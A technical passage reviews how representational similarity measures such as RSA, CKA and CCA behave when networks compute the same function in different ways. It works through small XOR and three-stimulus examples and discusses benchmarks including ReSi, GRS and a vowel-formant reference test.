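Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. The standard example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as r(z). Here are two possible networks:

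- P has hidden units r(x₁ − x₂) and r(x₂ − x₁), and its output is their sum.
- Q has hidden units r(x₁ + x₂) and r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second.

| Inputs | Hidden units of P | Hidden units of Q | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

P puts the two inputs with output 0 at the same point, and Q does so with the two inputs with output 1. Their correlation of distances is −0.89, although they produce the same outputs for all four inputs and neither has more hidden units than it needs. Each also discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no function could convert P's activation vectors into Q's or Q's into P's.

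P and Q agree on the four binary inputs but not on other numbers. For inputs of 2 and 2, P gives 0 and Q gives −2. One could therefore argue that they compute different functions and that their distances should differ.

### Changing the distances without changing the function

That argument does not apply to the networks in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026). A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, all the symmetries they consider affect the hidden activations by some combination of adding, duplicating and rescaling features, or by undoing these changes.

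Network X from the three-stimulus example can illustrate all three. Suppose its two hidden units are ReLUs and its output is their sum, so it outputs 0, 3 and 4 for stimuli A, B and C.

1. Duplicate the first unit and give each copy half of the original outgoing weight. The output stays the same, but the activation vector for B changes from (3, 0) to (3, 3, 0).
2. Multiply the second copy's incoming weights and constant by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. A ReLU unit responds in proportion, so its activation for B rises from 3 to 12, and the output is again unchanged.
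3. Go back to the original X and add two units that respond as network Z's units do, but ten times as strongly. Give them outgoing weights of zero, so that they cannot affect the output.

| Version of X | A to B | A to C | B to C | Correlation with original X | Correlation with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| First unit duplicated | 4.24 | 4 | 5.83 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
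| Second copy also rescaled | 12.37 | 4 | 13 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Original with Z's units added | 50.1 | 40.2 | 30.4 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

All four versions compute exactly the same function. Duplicating and rescaling one unit removes nearly all of the correlation with the original. In the last row, X matches Z almost perfectly, whatever function Z computes.

Duplicating and rescaling X's existing units cannot produce the last row. In X, B and C each activate a different unit, so the distance between them is always the longest of the three, while in Z it is the shortest. The correlation with Z therefore stays negative until X has new units.

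Theiss and colleagues explain this by splitting the table of dot products between stimuli into a sum with one term for each feature. Some terms come from features they call essential, because the function requires them. The other terms, such as those from the two disconnected units in step 3, are auxiliary. In a ReLU network, rescaling can give each term any positive weight. A wider network has room for more auxiliary terms.

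Similarity here is the Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two such tables. For a ReLU network that computes a given function, the range of possible scores against a fixed reference widens with every added unit until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the type of unit, the stimuli and the reference, but not on the function. If the reference is another network with the same type of unit and the same stimuli, the upper limit is 1.

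When the number of stimuli is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, and no stimulus is redundant, a network can score arbitrarily close to either 1 or −1 against any reference. For 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 input values each, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that a good measure should show differences in internal similarity where behaviour differs. The last row of the table shows that the correlation of distances cannot do this for every possible network. Another measure, such as CCA, would solve only part of the problem. CCA ignores duplication and rescaling because it is invariant to linear maps, but added units can change its score too.

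### Linear networks and noise

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) had already described this freedom completely for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network has weight matrices W₁ and W₂, hidden activations W₁x and output W₂W₁x. W₂ can cancel any invertible linear map applied to W₁, which is the part of this freedom already cited in favour of CCA. The hidden activations can change in further ways if some directions of the input do not matter to the task. To demonstrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve a simple task while the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

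They also simulated networks that drifted randomly among solutions with the same output. The RSA scores between these networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Using linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's was no more reliable as a comparison, because its success depended mostly on which kind of solution each network had.

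The more useful part of the paper is about what would lead a network to one particular table of similarities. Accuracy on new data cannot, because it depends only on the function the network computes. Robustness to input noise cannot either, because the noise passes through the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of weight matrices have the same product.

Noise in the weights is different. For a network that already solves the task, random errors in W₁ and W₂ add an expected cost that is proportional, with suitable scaling, to

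‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where X is here the table of inputs. The first term is the sum of the squared hidden activations and the second is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Large activations amplify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights amplify errors in the activations. All the solutions with the lowest cost have the same table of similarities.

The same sum can be calculated for the versions of network X above, although the exact result applies only to linear networks. It is 27 for the original, about 170 with the duplicated and rescaled unit, and 2,527 with Z's units added. Rescaling can lower the sum to a minimum of 14, where the distances are 1.73, 2 and 2.65. Adding a duplicate unit changes neither the minimum nor the distances there. Disconnected units can only increase the sum, so they have no activation at the minimum.

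The squares of these distances are 3, 4 and 7. The first two equal the outputs for B and C, so each feature's weight in the geometry matches its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, such networks have the same table of similarities at every width.

Braun and colleagues' formula also implies that if the stimuli are linearly independent in two different input codes, the solution most robust to noise in the weights has a table of similarities that depends only on the target outputs. Two linear networks with unrelated input codes would then agree perfectly. But if the targets are one-hot labels for equally common categories, the table puts every member of a category at one point and all the categories at equal distances, so the agreement would come entirely from the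 labels.

In the solution with the smallest weights, by contrast, the table also depends on the inputs. Two minimal-weight networks with different input encodings could therefore have different tables even though they produce the same outputs. This analysis doesn't cover Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, because they were nonlinear and had far more samples than input units.

### How much freedom training leaves

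Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the version of X with Z's units. Weight decay, a common method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually remove the disconnected units, because nothing in the task would maintain their incoming weights. It would also even out the incoming and outgoing weights of a rescaled unit.

Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. They then rescaled units, duplicated them or added disconnected ones without changing the function. The altered networks made no more errors than the originals without noise, but their errors rose faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because noise in the two copies partly averages out.

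The range of possible similarity scores among all networks that compute the same function grows with width. This is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider networks become more alike, because their finding concerns only the networks that training produces from similar starting points. That similarity may partly come from the starting points, since very wide networks may barely change their random initial features.

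Networks trained on the same task can also reach different solutions from different starting weights. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and found six solutions in two families. Solutions from opposite families had nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. Choosing the smallest weights would give each of the six functions a single similarity table at every width, but the two families would still differ.

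Lampinen and colleagues report that the bias towards easy features also generally persists under regularisation, including weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). This is probably compatible with the result that minimal weights make each feature count according to its contribution. That result concerns features that single units compute, whereas a network may need several partly cancelling units for one hard task.

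Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which could explain why large networks converge. Theiss and colleagues reply that a network's size usually grows with the difficulty of its task, so the range of possible geometries need not shrink. Their reply shows that difficulty alone does not guarantee convergence, but it is not evidence that large trained networks actually differ. Their proofs also cover only networks with one hidden layer.

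The freedom probably matters least when two networks have the same design and training method. It matters more when the methods differ, since Braun and colleagues' two ways of minimising a network's cost give different tables for the same function. It may matter most in comparisons with brains, whose constraints are largely unknown.

Researchers can partly check an artificial network by removing the units that have almost no effect on its output and recomputing the score. In the version of X with Z's units, this would leave every output unchanged and return the correlation with Z from 1.00 to −1.

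## Tests of the measures where the right answer is known

The altered versions of network X were built to compute the same function, so they are a small test of any similarity measure. In larger tests, researchers likewise train or alter networks so that they know in advance which pairs should be alike, then check whether the scores match what they expect.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt introduced the approach that later tests followed. They wanted a measure to respond to differences that affect a network's behaviour and to ignore those that come only from the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Ding and colleagues changed representations in ways already known, from other evidence, to affect a network's computation. Only some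 measures detected these changes.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite error in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*. When they moved a small subset of points in a layer's activation space, CKA changed greatly even though the categories remained separable.

A calculation shows how few points it takes. Suppose a layer's responses to 1,000 stimuli have an effective dimension of 25. Copy the layer and move one stimulus along a new direction in which no other stimulus varies. The output units can ignore that direction, so the copy can give exactly the same answers as the original. Let D be the distance moved, divided by the typical distance of a stimulus from the mean. The linear CKA between the layer and its copy is then about

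(40,000 + D²) / (200 · √(40,000 + 2D² + D⁴))

This is 0.72 when D is 14 and 0.10 when D is 45, and it approaches 0.005 as D grows. Nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 stays at about 0.999, because the move affects only the ten or so stimuli that had the moved one among their neighbours. A stimulus 14 times as far out as usual is extreme, but the dominant pictures in Nguyen and colleagues' wide ResNets suggest that trained networks can produce something similar.

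### The six tests of ReSi

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests in *ReSi*, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

| Test | What the researchers know | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How far two networks differ in accuracy | Give lower similarity to pairs that differ more |
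| Outputs | How far two networks differ in their answers to each item | Give lower similarity to pairs that differ more |
| Random labels | What share of each network's training labels was random | Score pairs with the same share higher |
| Shortcuts | How often an added feature gave away the label in training | Score pairs with the same rate higher |
| Augmentation | How heavily the training data were altered at random | Score pairs with the same amount higher |
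| Layer order | How far apart two layers are within one network | Give lower similarity to more distant layers |

The accuracy, output and layer tests use ten networks per design and dataset, which differ only in their seeds. The result of each of these tests is a rank correlation, with the sign set so that higher is better. The other three tests use groups of five networks, and their result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. A measure that scored pairs at random would get about the share of same-group pairs, which is 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

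The table below gives the results for one network of each kind: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on sentences from film reviews, and ResNet18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, in that order.

| Test | CKA | Distance correlation | RSA | Neighbour overlap | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.42, −0.10, 0.31 | 0.32, −0.23, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 |
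| Outputs | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.51, 0.26 | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.39, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.62, 0.83 | 0.72, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 |
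| Layer order | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 |

Despite its name, distance correlation is a different measure from Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances. It starts from the same Euclidean distance matrices but subtracts the mean of every row and column, and it keeps the diagonal. For networks X and Z, the correlation of distances is −1 and the distance correlation is 0.85. The benchmark's 24 measures don't include Laakso and Cottrell's exact 1998 measure, because the benchmark's RSA uses correlation distance and rank order.

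No measure did best for all three types of data. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap did best for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well for graphs. Procrustes distance, which had done well in Ding and colleagues' tests, ranked in the top half for all three types, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit their task.

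The right answer is less certain in the test with random labels than in some of the others. This test assumes that networks trained on equally random labels have similar representations, but Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on the same scrambled labels did not have similar later layers. If that also holds here, a measure could get a lower score for correctly showing differences between networks in the same group. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what the networks learn.

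The shortcut test is better justified. The researchers put random shortcuts into the test items, so a network that relies on the shortcut should group the items differently from one that ignores it. Nearly every measure in the table separated the image networks perfectly, which shows that the measures can detect a shortcut when the stimuli separate it from the other features. This is consistent with the result of Dujmović and colleagues, who got RSA to miss such a difference by choosing pixel positions whose distances matched those of the normal network.

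### How closely the scores follow behaviour

The first two tests matter most for inferring function from similarity, and their correlations are mostly weak. They are also uncertain, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so one unusual network can shift the result considerably. The published tables mark correlations of about 0.30 as significant at the 5% level, which would be right for 45 independent pairs, but these pairs are not independent.

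Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report higher figures with measures that combine several layers. They turn each layer's table of similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk among the n stimuli. For CKA, they centre the table, scale it down until no entry is below −1/n, and add 1/n to every entry, so that each row sums to 1. They then multiply the tables of several layers and compare the two networks' products using either CKA (AD-CKA) or distance correlation (AD-DistCorr).

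The random walk contributes less than it may seem to, because the added constant vanishes when the product is centred. AD-CKA therefore compares products of the layers' centred similarity tables. When the layers share their main directions, multiplying the tables gives those directions more weight, as squaring a list of numbers increases the share of the largest. So the new measures are probably at least as sensitive as ordinary CKA to a few extreme stimuli.

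The last column of the table below gives the highest result among ReSi's original 24 measures. SST-2 is the set of film-review sentences, and the task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Network, dataset and test | CKA | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr | Best original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, SST-2, outputs | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI, outputs | 0.08 | −0.31 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
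| BERT, SST-2, accuracy | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BERT, MNLI, accuracy | 0.18 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-100, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| VGG19, ImageNet-100, accuracy | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100, accuracy | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.47 |

The measure that had a correlation of 0.74 with behaviour for SmolLM2 had one of −0.34 on another dataset, for the same layers of the same design. The highest correlation with behaviour in Khandaita and Gerken's tables is 0.79, for the outputs of ALBERT on SST-2, but the measure that reached it got only 0.04 on MNLI. That measure also matches units one to one, so it does not apply directly to layers of unequal width.

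The comparison also favours the new measures because the older ones used only the last hidden layer. Khandaita and Gerken used different sets of layers for different designs and tests, and report that the best choice depends on the test. If they chose the layers that gave the best benchmark results, the high figures are somewhat inflated.

They also ran the hardest of Ding and colleagues' tests, in a benchmark now called GRS. It uses 100 BERT models, made by combining ten seeds for the original training with ten for the later training on a specific task. For each layer, the reference is the model with the highest accuracy on unfamiliar sentences that test the handling of antonyms or numbers. The test checks whether, among the other 99 models, those with lower accuracy have representations that differ more from the reference model's.

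| Measure | Antonyms | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| CKA | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Weighted CCA | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| AD-CKA | 0.41 | 0.20 |

(The published table gives two rank correlations for each result, with labels that may be swapped. These are the larger ones.)

AD-CKA has a clear lead, but its correlation of 0.41 corresponds to only about 17% of the variance in the ranks. Part of the lead may come from the procedure, because the benchmark computes a correlation at each layer and averages the results for the older measures, but combines all eight layers before computing one correlation for AD-CKA. Averaging the older measures' scores across layers before computing their correlations would make the comparison fairer.

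Weak correlations do not prove that the measures are faulty. Networks that differ only in their seeds may have nearly the same accuracy, which leaves little difference to detect, and two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Representations can also differ greatly while the outputs stay the same, as in the altered versions of network X. The results do, however, rule out using any of these scores as a general substitute for comparing the networks' behavior.

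### A reference taken from phonetics

In the tests above, the right answer comes from how the networks were trained or how they behave. Khaous and Wisniewski took it instead from the acoustics of vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, depend on how high and how far forward the tongue is. Standard signal processing recovers them from a recording. Their frequencies give each vowel a position in a plane, and the distances between vowels do not depend on the networks being tested.

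One study computed category means for the vowels of fifteen languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories. It then used rank correlation to compare the distances between these means with the distances in the formant plane. The 27 representations tested included untrained networks and an image model given pictures of the sound spectrum.

They measured effect sizes as a percentage of the interval from the untrained networks' median score (0.50) to a perfect score, calculated separately for each measure. The advantage of pre-trained models over spectral features without learning was 9.4% of this interval under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes distance, so the choice of measure hardly affected its size.

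The choice of vowels affected the advantage much more. The researchers drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes and computed the advantage of one pre-trained model over one spectral representation for each set. With five vowels, the advantage averaged 0.0545, but it differed by an average of 0.146 between two random sets. The average advantage was almost the same whatever the number of vowels, but the standard deviation fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with twenty. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because two random sets of twenty drawn from 28 vowels share about fourteen, while two sets of five share about one.

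Other choices made before applying any measure also affected the results. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Spectral representations have only one layer, and picking the best layer of each deep model accounted for 46% of the deep models' reported advantage over them.

The paper's title, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, fairly summarizes the results on the size of the advantage but is less accurate about how the representations rank. The next table gives the correlation between two rankings for English that differ in either the measure or the set of vowels. The second column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to tell from the rest.

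| What changed | All 27 representations | The other 16 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA replaced by Procrustes distance | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Another random set of 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Another random set of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Another random set of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or 20 vowels, changing the measure alters the ranking more than changing the vowels does. The reverse is true only with very few vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge this and note that some of their languages have inventories that small.

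They also note that the results on choosing and merging vowels come from English alone, and that they repeated only the layer-selection result outside speech, with images of simple shapes. A speech model that matches the formant plane less closely is not necessarily worse, since it may, for example, also register vowel length. A representation made of the first four formants contains both coordinates of the reference, yet it scored only 0.76, below the spectral features at 0.85. This is probably because the reference adjusts the frequencies to human hearing and standardises them, while the raw formants stay in their original units.

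### Whether the tests vary width or input encoding

Most of these tests compare networks with equally wide layers and the same input encoding.

| Test | Widths compared | Input encodings compared |
|---|---|---|
| GRS, hardest test | Equal | Same |
| ReSi, first five tests | Equal | Same |
| ReSi, layer order | Unequal in some networks | Same |
| Vowel distances | 4 to 1,024, each against a plane | Different |

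The shortcuts and augmentation in ReSi change the content of the training data but not its format, and Klabunde and colleagues leave comparisons between modalities to future work.

In the layer-order test, weighted CCA scores a perfect 1.00 on BERT and GraphSAGE, whose hidden layers all have the same width. It scores 0.11 on ResNet18, whose layers have more channels towards the output. This fits its poor results in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. But even a measure that responded only to width could do fairly well on ResNet18, because layers that are close together are more likely to have similar widths. A high score on ResNet18 therefore doesn't show that a measure handles unequal widths correctly.

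The vowel test comes closest to comparing networks with different inputs and widths. Its representations are computed from raw sound, spectral values or pictures of spectra. Each has its own width, so the test can't separate the effect of width from the effects of input and training. Width may affect CKA considerably. With 15 vowels and a two-dimensional reference, the formula for random layers gives a chance score of about 0.34 for a representation with 1,024 units and about 0.16 for one with four. The rank correlation that Khaous and Wisniewski mainly rely on does not have this problem.

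A small change to ReSi's shortcut design would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could train each group of networks at two widths, say 50 and 1,000 units, and with two input encodings of the same pictures. A good measure should rate a narrow and a wide network that both rely on the shortcut as more similar than two wide networks when only one relies on it. If it rated the two wide networks as more similar, width would be affecting the score more than what the networks had learned.
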